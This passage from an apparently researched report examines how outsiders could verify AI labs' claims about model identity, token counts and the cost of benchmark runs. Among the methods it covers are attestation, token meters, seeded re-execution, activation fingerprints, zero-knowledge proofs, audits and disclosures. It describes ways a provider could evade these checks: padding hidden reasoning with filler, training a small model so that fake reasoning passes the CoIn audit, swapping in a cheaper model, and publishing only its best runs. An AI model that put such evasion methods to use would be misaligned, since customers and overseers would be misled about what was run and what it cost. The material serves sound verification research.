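4. The user verifies the signature, checks that the random number is the right one (an old report would have a different one) and compares the hashes with those the lab has published.
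5. The user encrypts the question with the key from the report, so only that program can read it.

A lab could publish a hash of a model's weights next to its benchmark score without revealing the weights. Customers could then check whether the model on sale is the one that achieved the score. With o3, they had to rely on OpenAI to confirm that the released model differed from the preview.

A matching software hash means little unless somebody has examined the software. A program could load the advertised weights, hash them and then answer with a smaller model. Cai and colleagues therefore say this approach needs open-source software and a way to distribute the hashes. A lab that wants to keep its serving software secret could show it to an auditor instead, but users would have to trust the auditor.

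Cai and colleagues measured the overhead with Llama 3 8B on one H100:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Ordinary mode | Trusted mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% lower |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% lower |
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |

The 3% figure matters most to a provider, because commercial servers handle many requests at once. It would add about a tenth of a cent to the provider's cost of just under 4 cents in the earlier worked example. But the figure comes from a small model on a single chip. A large reasoning model runs on many chips that constantly exchange data, and protecting that traffic could increase the overhead.

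Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves the user's trust from the provider to the chip maker. The user has to trust the maker's signing keys, firmware and protection against side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or power use). Anyone who extracted a signing key could sign false reports.

Physical attacks are a particular concern because the lab under scrutiny, or a cloud company it pays, usually has the chips in its own building. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the field by the consultancy noze, quotes an Nvidia whitepaper that puts sophisticated physical attacks on the H100 out of scope. Running the benchmark in an independent data centre would reduce this risk.

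Song also points out that this kind of attestation depends on specific GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic served some of Claude's traffic from TPUs in 2025, so Nvidia's system could not have covered all of it.

### Signed token meters

A lab could also use secure hardware just to count tokens, with a meter like the one Hoque and colleagues describe. The model runs on ordinary chips, and the provider passes the output to a small isolated program, which counts the tokens and signs a receipt that ties the count to the request. The meter would settle disputes over visible text, such as whether "Damascus" was one token or four.

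When reasoning is hidden, a provider can inflate the token count because the meter counts whatever the provider submits. Suppose a model writes 10,000 reasoning tokens and a 1,000-token answer. At $10 per million tokens, the correct bill is $0.11. If the provider adds 40,000 tokens of filler from a tiny model, the meter counts 51,000 tokens and signs a valid receipt for $0.51. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing closed models, notes that the visible output gives no sign of a false count.

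Filler takes little compute to produce. Hoque and colleagues trained a small language model to write fake reasoning that would pass CoIn, the audit that checks whether hidden text is relevant to the answer. The fake text passed the audit while raising token counts by an average of 770%.

A lab could do the reverse to make its benchmark run look cheap. If it generated eight samples and submitted only the one it chose, the receipt would show 51,000 tokens when the model had generated 408,000. To prevent both kinds of misreporting, the meter has to be part of the program that runs the model, and the attestation has to cover that whole program.

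### Why the same input can give different outputs

The most direct way to check a run is to repeat it with the same model, but an honest repetition often gives a different output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the sampling was greedy, meaning that the model always picked its most likely token.

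The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

These are the same differences in hardware, software and batching that change log probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' requests can also affect which experts process a token. When two tokens are nearly tied, these small differences can make the model pick the other one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

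Software that always adds in the same order can remove most of this variation, as long as the hardware and the program stay the same. A verifier could then demand an exact match. But providers use several types of chip and often change their software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect that verifiers will usually need a statistical test.

### Repeating a run with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' first method, Token-DiFR, removes the deliberate randomness from the comparison. Computers generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone with the same seed gets the same numbers. Many serving programs choose each token by adding such a number to the model's own score for every candidate:

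*total = model's score + temperature × random number*

The candidate with the highest total becomes the next token. The check works as follows:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, and the provider generates the answer as usual.
2. The verifier, who has the same weights, feeds the question and the finished answer into the model in one pass. The model gives its scores for every position in the text.
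3. At each position, the verifier adds the same random numbers and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The verifier subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. The result is zero if the two tokens match.
5. The verifier averages these differences, after capping very large ones, and compares the average with those from honest runs on various chips.

Suppose the temperature is 1, the model's scores are 2.0 for "red" and 1.6 for "blue", and the seed gives 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the provider should have written "blue". Writing "red" would add 0.2 to the sum of differences. If the totals had been 2.500 and 2.499, rounding could have reversed them, but that mistake would add only 0.001.

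Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The test also detected 4-bit quantised copies of a model with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, and a score of 1 is perfect. Tests that use only the output text, without a shared seed, often miss quantised copies.

Smaller changes took more evidence to detect. When the provider stored the model's record of earlier text in 8 bits instead of 16, detection typically required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the basic version of the test couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from different chips. Combining the differences in another way fixed this.

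A long chain of reasoning contains far more than 5,000 tokens, so one answer might be enough to check a reasoning model. But the experiments used answers of at most 512 tokens, and the four main alterations didn't include 8-bit weights.

Repeating a run this way also costs less than the original, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one. Checking the answer in the worked example would therefore cost about a cent. The verifier can also check just a random sample of the answers.

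The verifier should choose the seed, because a provider that chose its own could try many seeds and submit the luckiest run, which would still pass verification.

For a closed model, the main obstacle is access. The verifier needs the weights, the full text (including hidden reasoning) and the seed. Song points out that a customer of a closed API never has all of these. The lab would have to give them to a party that both sides trust, or let inspectors run the check on its premises.

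### Fingerprints of activations

If the provider can't share its seeds, it can record activations, the numbers the model computes internally to produce each token. Activations reveal much more about the model than the tokens do, because two models with different weights have slightly different activations even when they produce the same token. A full record would be very large, so the provider stores a compact fingerprint.

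*TOPLOC* (2025) records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and their positions, and encodes them in a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. The fingerprints for a 51,000-token answer would total about 411 kilobytes. The verifier runs the model on the same text and checks whether the largest activations are in the same places. The paper reports that the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

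Karvonen and colleagues dispute part of this result. They write that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation. When they instead trained a classifier on TOPLOC's measurements, it detected 4-bit copies with relatively few tokens. The fingerprints therefore seem to contain enough information to detect quantisation, and the disagreement is about where to set the threshold.

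Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the list of activations by a random matrix *P* that both sides know:

*fingerprint = P × activations*

If the model has 4,096 activations at that point and *P* has eight rows, the fingerprint is only eight numbers. These random projections roughly preserve distances, so lists of activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart. The method detected 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, where the two sides used different chips, it matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 7.25 bytes per token instead of 32.

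Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the advertised model wrote the text. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the advertised model over the finished text and record its activations. This could save more than half the cost if the cheaper model was small enough, because processing a finished text is so much faster than writing it. The saving is possible even though the provider would still have to do the full model's computation, which Karvonen and colleagues argue would defeat the purpose.

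### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A lab could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's weights secret. Unlike re-execution, this doesn't require anyone outside the lab to have the model.

The largest published demonstration is FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic collaborators. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as protection against a routing service that secretly substitutes another model or an attacker who alters the text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. The process has these steps:

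1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fits only one exact set of weights. Computing it takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. The model answers as usual.
3. Afterwards, the provider runs a separate program, the prover, over the question and answer. The prover records the steps of the calculation and commits to this record with hashes.
4. The hashes determine which random checks the proof has to contain. Changing the record would change the checks, so the provider can't prepare a false record that passes checks it already knows.
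5. The user downloads the 6.5-megabyte commitment once and an 18.78-megabyte proof for each request. Checking a proof takes 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

On one H100, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second when it handles 24 requests together, but only 17 when it handles one at a time (Razzaq 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load. Song describes the baseline as the time the model takes to process finished text. Generating text is slower, so the overhead is probably smaller relative to the total GPU time for an answer.

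*Sable* (2026), another proof system, compares proving times per parameter and token. Converted to tokens per second for the models in each test, its figures are:

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.5 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 42 to 65 | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17 billion active parameters | about 105 | Yes |

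*Sable* attributes part of its system's advantage over zkLLM to better chips. The system also skips the work of hiding the weights, so a closed lab couldn't use it in its present form to prove its model's answers to the public.

Proofs have looked less practical than they are, partly because of a misleading estimate. The rate in *Sable*'s comparison implies that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove about 2,000 tokens. A 2,000-token answer would therefore take about 13 minutes if one proof covers the whole finished text, as in FlashProve. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a calculation that applies the 803 seconds to each token, which gives about 18 days for the same answer.

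Outsiders have also begun to check the proving speeds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated a published test on a model with 270 million parameters and reached 89% of the reported speed.

### Could a lab prove a benchmark run?

A 72-fold overhead is far too much for everyday traffic, but a lab might accept it for a benchmark. The o3 preview's six-sample run on the semi-private ARC-AGI tasks used 33.5 million tokens. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would take 85 hours to prove them all, which would cost about $170 at $2 an hour. Proving the 1,024-sample run would take about 14,400 chip-hours and cost $28,800, compared with ARC Prize's latest estimate of $456,000 for the run itself. These figures assume that the preview had as many active parameters as Llama 4 Maverick, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many it had.

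The lab could also prove only a sample, provided that it first committed to all its answers and an outsider then chose which ones to check. If 5% of the answers came from the wrong model, 60 random checks would find at least one of them with 95% probability:

*1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%*

Length is a harder problem than price. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, and the preview's samples on those tasks averaged over 55,000. Attention takes more work per token in a longer text, so the real cost would be higher than these estimates. Attestable, a more recent proof service, states a limit of 16,000 tokens for Google's Gemma 4 31B. noze notes that Attestable's launch post omits the proving time, memory requirement and name of the proof system, so outsiders can't assess the claim.

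The proof may also not describe the real run. Song writes that FlashProve and similar systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, while providers serve models with floating-point arithmetic. The two versions can choose different tokens when the tokens' scores are close, and an honest provider would then be unable to prove its own answer.

Song's design instead leaves the normal serving software in place, records its calculations and checks a random sample of them within a rounding tolerance. At the default setting, it makes 105 checks on each of three groups of calculations. A provider that got half of one group wrong would pass those checks with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability needs to be very low because a dishonest provider could privately prepare up to 2⁶⁴ versions and submit one that passed. Its chance of success would then be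 about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

However, the default setting can miss a provider that gets slightly less than half of the computation wrong. Lowering this limit to 10% requires 691 checks per group and about 6.6 times the resources for the proof. The design also needs to scale up much more than FlashProve does. A proof for a 600-million-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song also hasn't finished the argument that this version hides the weights.

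### Cheaper proofs

Some researchers have reduced the work of proving a model's computation by proving less of it or revealing more information. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly chosen layers and reports results for models as large as Llama 2 70B, though the result for that model comes from a single run. Song notes that the paper's prototype doesn't hide the model's weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method in which the prover commits to all the activations and then reveals only those along a path through the model. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But users who don't have the model also need the weights along each path, so a closed lab would disclose a small part of its model with every check.

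*Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with the Llama model but is a separate project, makes the user's computer do the checking. It relies on the fact that a multiplication is easier to check than to carry out. To check a claim that *A × B = C* for three large matrices, the user can pick a random list of numbers *r* and compare two short results:

*A × (B × r) = C × r*

If *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, this check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications than computing *A × B* in full. With *Maverick*, the server only has to generate the answer, but the user has to store 3.3 gigabytes of data for Llama 4. Most of that is the embedding table, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers, which a closed lab might not want to share.

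### Which claims the methods support

| Method | Model identity | Token count | Operations | Total spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the whole serving program | Yes, if the lab has published the hashes | Yes, if the program counts the tokens | Only if the model's size is public | No |
| Signed token meter | No | Only the tokens submitted | No | No |
| Re-execution with a shared seed | Yes, within rounding error | Yes, for the text the verifier receives | Yes, because the verifier has the model | No |
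| Activation fingerprints | Shows that the model processed the text | Doesn't show that the model wrote it | A minimum for processing the text | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes, for the text it covers | A minimum, if the model's size is public | No |
| Complete record of hardware use | No | No | Chip-hours, but not operations | Yes |

The entries for operations depend on how much the lab wants to hide. Llama 4 Maverick's size is public, so a reader can estimate the operations by multiplying the number of proved tokens by twice the active parameters. Song's design also hides the number of layers and their width, and gives only upper limits on size. With such a proof, a reader could be sure which model answered but still not know how much computation it did.

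Even when the model size is known, a proof gives only a minimum for the compute used. It shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but the provider may have done other work that the record leaves out.

### Unreported runs

Suppose a lab's model solves an average of 60% of the tasks in a 120-task benchmark. The lab runs the benchmark 20 times and publishes only the best result. By the earlier formula, each score has a standard error of up to 4.5 percentage points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the lab could report about 68%. If each run cost $5, the lab would report a cost of $5 after spending $100. It could still attach a valid proof to every answer in the published run.

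A tester can make this harder by sending the lab a random number that the proof has to include. The lab then has to prepare the proof after it receives the number, but it could still do 20 runs at that point, all at once if it has enough chips. If the tester also chooses the seed, repeating the run helps the lab much less, though rounding differences can still change the answers. None of this reveals what the lab spent earlier on trying out prompts, harnesses and versions of the model.

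Checking total spend therefore requires a record of everything the hardware did. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a record to verify an agreed slowdown of AI development. Each company would log all its computation in GPU-hours, with the type of work, the user, the chip and the model. The entries should add up to the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were available, so unexplained hours would suggest unreported work.

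Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic version robust enough against companies that want to cheat. They estimate that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 100,000 chips, 6% of a month's capacity is 4.3 million chip-hours, or $8.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is about 19 times ARC Prize's estimate of the cost of the o3 preview's 1,024-sample run on the semi-private tasks. A company-wide record could therefore be accurate enough to verify a slowdown and still omit every discarded benchmark run.

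A smaller record would be easier to check. If a lab ran a benchmark on 48 chips that an outsider had isolated from the lab's other machines for ten days, the run could not have used more than 11,520 chip-hours, including discarded attempts. The Kaggle competitions on ARC-AGI limit the final run in much the same way. The record would still omit any practice runs on other machines.

The same gap affects proposals to verify a pause in AI training by checking that chips run only approved models. Lui (2026) notes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that such checks would need additional measures to account for undeclared computation.

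### What the labs offer

Closed labs have published research on these methods, but it doesn't yet let customers check a benchmark claim. Anthropic released FlashProve as a prototype and tested it on Meta's model instead of Claude. Pogorelec reports that the company warned that the paper, the formal protocol and the working code may not match exactly. The verifier on the user's side has a slower formal counterpart written in Lean, and the two agreed on every test proof, but the program that generates the proofs has no such formal support.

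Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes servers that can decrypt data only after passing a check that they are trustworthy. The design is meant to protect users' data and the model's weights. To verify a benchmark result, an outsider would also need published hashes and a count of the generated tokens.

Google's attested service, Private AI Compute, described in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, is also mainly meant to protect users' privacy. According to noze, the evidence that providers offer in production today consists of logs that they keep themselves.

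Proof of the model's identity is probably the closest to practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from a meeting of verification researchers, describes it as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since developers also want to detect tampering with their own models. The broader technical tools for verifying an international agreement on AI aren't ready to deploy, according to David (in Somerville) (2026) in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-expert's overview.

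## Inspection inside the lab, audited accounts and legal duties

A lab's records include information that a proof attached to one answer leaves out, such as which runs the lab discarded and how much rent it paid for its chips. Outsiders who can see part of these records include evaluators invited by the lab, accountants who audit its books, and regulators who can demand documents. Their published work is mostly about safety, company finances and legal compliance, but some of it is relevant to cost.

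### What evaluators get to see

The best-known outside evaluators include the UK's AI Security Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks. All three have tested models before release. In late 2024, for example, the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

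Some evaluators have also seen material that customers don't get. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI shared the model's full reasoning on some tasks, along with unpublished background information. An evaluator with the full reasoning can count the tokens and compare the count with the bill, but may still not know about samples the system discarded.

METR used its access to assess whether GPT-5 was dangerous, not what it cost to run. It disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI would have allowed a less favourable report.

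This kind of access is usually voluntary, so a lab can narrow or end it. Anthropic may offer more access than it has so far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing as accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the lab. How much they could learn about a benchmark run would depend on whether their agreement covered the logs of the company's computing jobs.

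### The US government's cost comparisons

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has compared the cost of Chinese and American models at least twice. It published the first comparison on 30 September 2025. This covered three DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* (2025). NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged behind in performance, cost, security and adoption.

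The second comparison had a different result. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. The difference ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The method had four steps:

1. CAISI looked for an American model to compare with V4 Pro. It excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.
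2. It ran V4 Pro's published weights on rented H200 and B200 chips, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for configuration errors, it first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the GPQA-Diamond science questions.
3. For each benchmark, it selected the tasks that both models had solved.
4. It calculated the average cost of those tasks from the developers' list prices.

The two models were about equally capable. CAISI combined their results into ratings of 800 for V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini, with 95% margins of 28 and 46 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points, so the 51-point gap could be due to chance.

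Each model is cheaper than the other on some list prices, so which one costs less depends on the type of task. The table below applies CAISI's prices to three hypothetical tasks and assumes that both models use the same number of tokens.

| Task | New input | Cached input | Output | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hard question | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| Long document | 100,000 | 0 | 5,000 | $0.19 | $0.10 |
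| Agent with a long history | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | $0.19 | $0.28 |

V4 Pro's output price is only 23% lower than GPT-5.4 mini's, so the 53% saving must also come from a difference in token use or a lot of cached input, for which DeepSeek charges less than a fifth of OpenAI's price.

Counting only tasks that both models solved keeps a model from looking cheap just because it gives up early, but it also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose two models solve the same 40 tasks out of 100 at $1 each. On each of the other 60, one gives up after spending $1 and the other after spending $5. CAISI's method would rate them as equally expensive, although the first costs $100 in total and the second costs $340. On CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark, each model solved only about 32% of the tasks, so the cost comparison leaves out at least two thirds of them.

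CAISI ran V4 Pro itself, so it could have measured the chip-hours and estimated what the model costs to serve. It used DeepSeek's list price instead, which is more useful to a customer and allows a comparison with GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI has not published that model's weights, so CAISI presumably had to rely on OpenAI's token counts.

CAISI is part of the US government, so it is independent of the labs but not of the rivalry between the US and China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented its first evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". The second evaluation gives some reason to trust the method, since it found the Chinese model cheaper. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. The two evaluations disagree on cost, but this doesn't show that either was wrong, because the models and prices had changed in the meantime.

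### Graded audits

Evaluators currently negotiate access case by case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), would replace this with audits graded by how much assurance they give. The four levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

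The proposal concerns safety and security, so a misleading price per task would not be an auditor's main interest, but the amount of computation also matters for safety. The o3 preview scored 12 points higher on ARC-AGI's semi-private tasks with 1,024 samples than with six. A lab that tested a model for dangerous abilities with only a few samples could similarly underestimate what the model could do for a user with a large budget.

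To check the cost of one published run, a time-limited audit might be enough if the lab opened these records:

- the log of the computing job, with the chips it used and for how long
- the model version, the harness and the reasoning effort
- every sample and its token count, including samples that the system discarded
- the rate the company pays for a chip-hour

Suppose the log shows that a run occupied 64 chips for 90 minutes, and the company pays $2 per chip-hour. The run cost $192. If it produced 33.5 million tokens, each chip generated an average of 97 tokens per second. The auditor could compare that rate with the model's normal speed on the same chips. If the chips could not have generated tokens that fast, other machines must have done part of the work.

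An auditor would need far more access to rule out unreported runs, because the lab could leave the logs of those runs out of the folder it hands over. Only an audit near the highest level, with records of all the company's chips, could rule them out with much confidence.

Another difficulty is that the audited company may pay its auditor, as is usual in financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of this arrangement. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The undisclosed funding behind FrontierMath caused similar suspicion.

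### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its prospectus is the first detailed public account of what it spends on computation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the figures for the first half of the year. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, adds third-quarter figures from an amendment Anthropic filed on 2 November.

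| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Expense per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.163 billion | $2.334 billion | $2.01 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | $8.945 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | $9.863 billion | $0.58 |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.242 billion | $18.808 billion | $0.57 |

The nine-month totals match the sum of the two shorter periods. Anthropic also reports revenue divided by this expense, which it calls "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a ratio of 2.08 for the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion and the expense $5.6 billion. The company therefore spent 48 cents on computation for every dollar of revenue. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the filing, calculates that the figure was $2.51 at the start of 2025.

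The 48 cents includes spending on computation that doesn't serve customers, so Sacra warns against reading it as the cost of serving a dollar's worth of Claude. The ratio therefore doesn't give a gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

The ratio of revenue to computing cost also depends on accounting choices. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and the computation costs $40. Anthropic's method counts $100 in revenue, for a ratio of 2.5, while OpenAI's counts $80, for a ratio of 2. A reader could mistake this for a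 difference in how efficiently the two companies' models run.

In a US filing, an independent auditor's opinion covers whether the annual statements present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. A company may include unaudited figures for part of a year, so the 2026 figures don't need an auditor's opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, doesn't vouch for them either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

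The figures still deserve more trust than numbers in a product announcement, because investors can sue over material errors in a registration statement once it takes effect. Outsiders can also use contracts disclosed by suppliers to check whether Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense is plausible. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX disclosed a contract under which Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, this contract came to $3.75 billion, or 38% of that expense.

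### From a company total to one run

A benchmark run is too small to show up in these accounts. ARC Prize's latest estimate for the o3 preview's 1,024-sample run on the semi-private tasks is $456,000. Anthropic's expense for the first half of 2026, $8.945 billion, is rounded to the nearest million, so a run of that size might not change the figure.

An auditor would not look for it either, because auditors concentrate on errors large enough to affect an investor's decisions. A common rule of thumb sets that threshold at 0.5% to 1% of revenue. For Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, 0.5% is about $23 million, or the cost of 50 such runs.

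An outsider could instead try to apply the company's average cost to a single run. At Sacra's price for Claude Fable 5.1, the internal model's 16-million-token session behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithms would sell for $800. The second-quarter average of 48 cents per dollar gives a cost of $385, and the third-quarter average of 58 cents gives $465. The estimates differ mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at higher prices, which raised its average but not the cost of this session.

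A third margin figure comes from the headline of Palazzolo's newsletter, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that 85% is the margin on serving paying customers, the session cost $120, much less than the other two estimates. The highest of the three estimates is almost four times the lowest, and all of them assume that the internal model costs as much to run as an average Claude model with the same list price. They also treat a dollar of revenue as a dollar at list price, although subscriptions bring in 21% of Anthropic's revenue and subscribers don't pay by the token.

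Even complete accounts might not settle what a run cost, because much of the spending is fixed. Tully reports that Anthropic's computing contracts came to $630 billion in the October filing, and that the company can't cancel 70% of them by value. A benchmark run at night on otherwise idle chips adds little to the company's spending, while the same run at a busy hour may mean turning away paying customers. An accountant who divides the rent evenly over the hours used would report the same cost for both runs. A lab could defend either a very low figure or a much higher one, so a cost claim needs to include the method of calculation.

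### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include the computation used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must also describe how the company evaluated the model and what it found. The Act exempts open-source models unless they are in this class.

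A code of practice from July 2025 turns the list into a form. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. On the form, companies report the number of operations the model uses on a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and describe the task and the hardware. They report operations rather than energy because the energy a model uses to answer also depends on things other than the model.

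This entry would give a regulator the number that outsiders lack for closed models. If a company reported 2 × 10¹⁶ operations for 100,000 tokens, the standard approximation would give:

*active parameters ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ / (2 × 100,000) = 100 billion*

The regulator could then convert any token count for that model into approximate operations, but would still need to know how many samples the system used. The form covers an example task that the company chooses, so it doesn't show how much computation produced an advertised score.

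These entries are not public. The company gives them to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities on request. Businesses that build products on the model receive a shorter set of documents without the computation and energy figures, and officials must protect trade secrets. A regulator could therefore know that a company's public claim was misleading while customers continued to rely on it.

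The documentation duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and further information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or to the source code. It can also fine a company for withholding information or giving a misleading answer, up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue is about $138 million.

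The threat of a fine makes an answer to the Commission more credible than a blog post. But the Commission has these powers to enforce the Act and investigate serious risks, and the price of a benchmark run would rarely be relevant to either. The documentation duties apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a lab announces but never sells, like the o3 preview, even though its results are the hardest for outsiders to check.

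### Why labs keep their records closed

Labs have understandable reasons for secrecy. A competitor could use a model's raw reasoning to train its own model, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning. Logs may also contain customers' data or a benchmark's unpublished questions. Serving costs reveal how far a company could cut its prices. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with Anthropic's published figures in mind.

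These reasons support restricting who sees the records, but they don't require a lab to exclude every auditor. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could confirm a run's chip-hours without publishing the model's size or reasoning. The agreement would have to let the auditor publish unfavourable results too, because otherwise a lab could commission several checks and release only those that support its claims.

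Companies make such choices even in formal disclosures. According to Morningstar, SpaceX said in an early draft of its filing that it had built its first two Colossus II computing clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry's usual cost. SpaceX deleted the figure from a later version. It became public because PitchBook, a financial data company, had reviewed the earlier draft.
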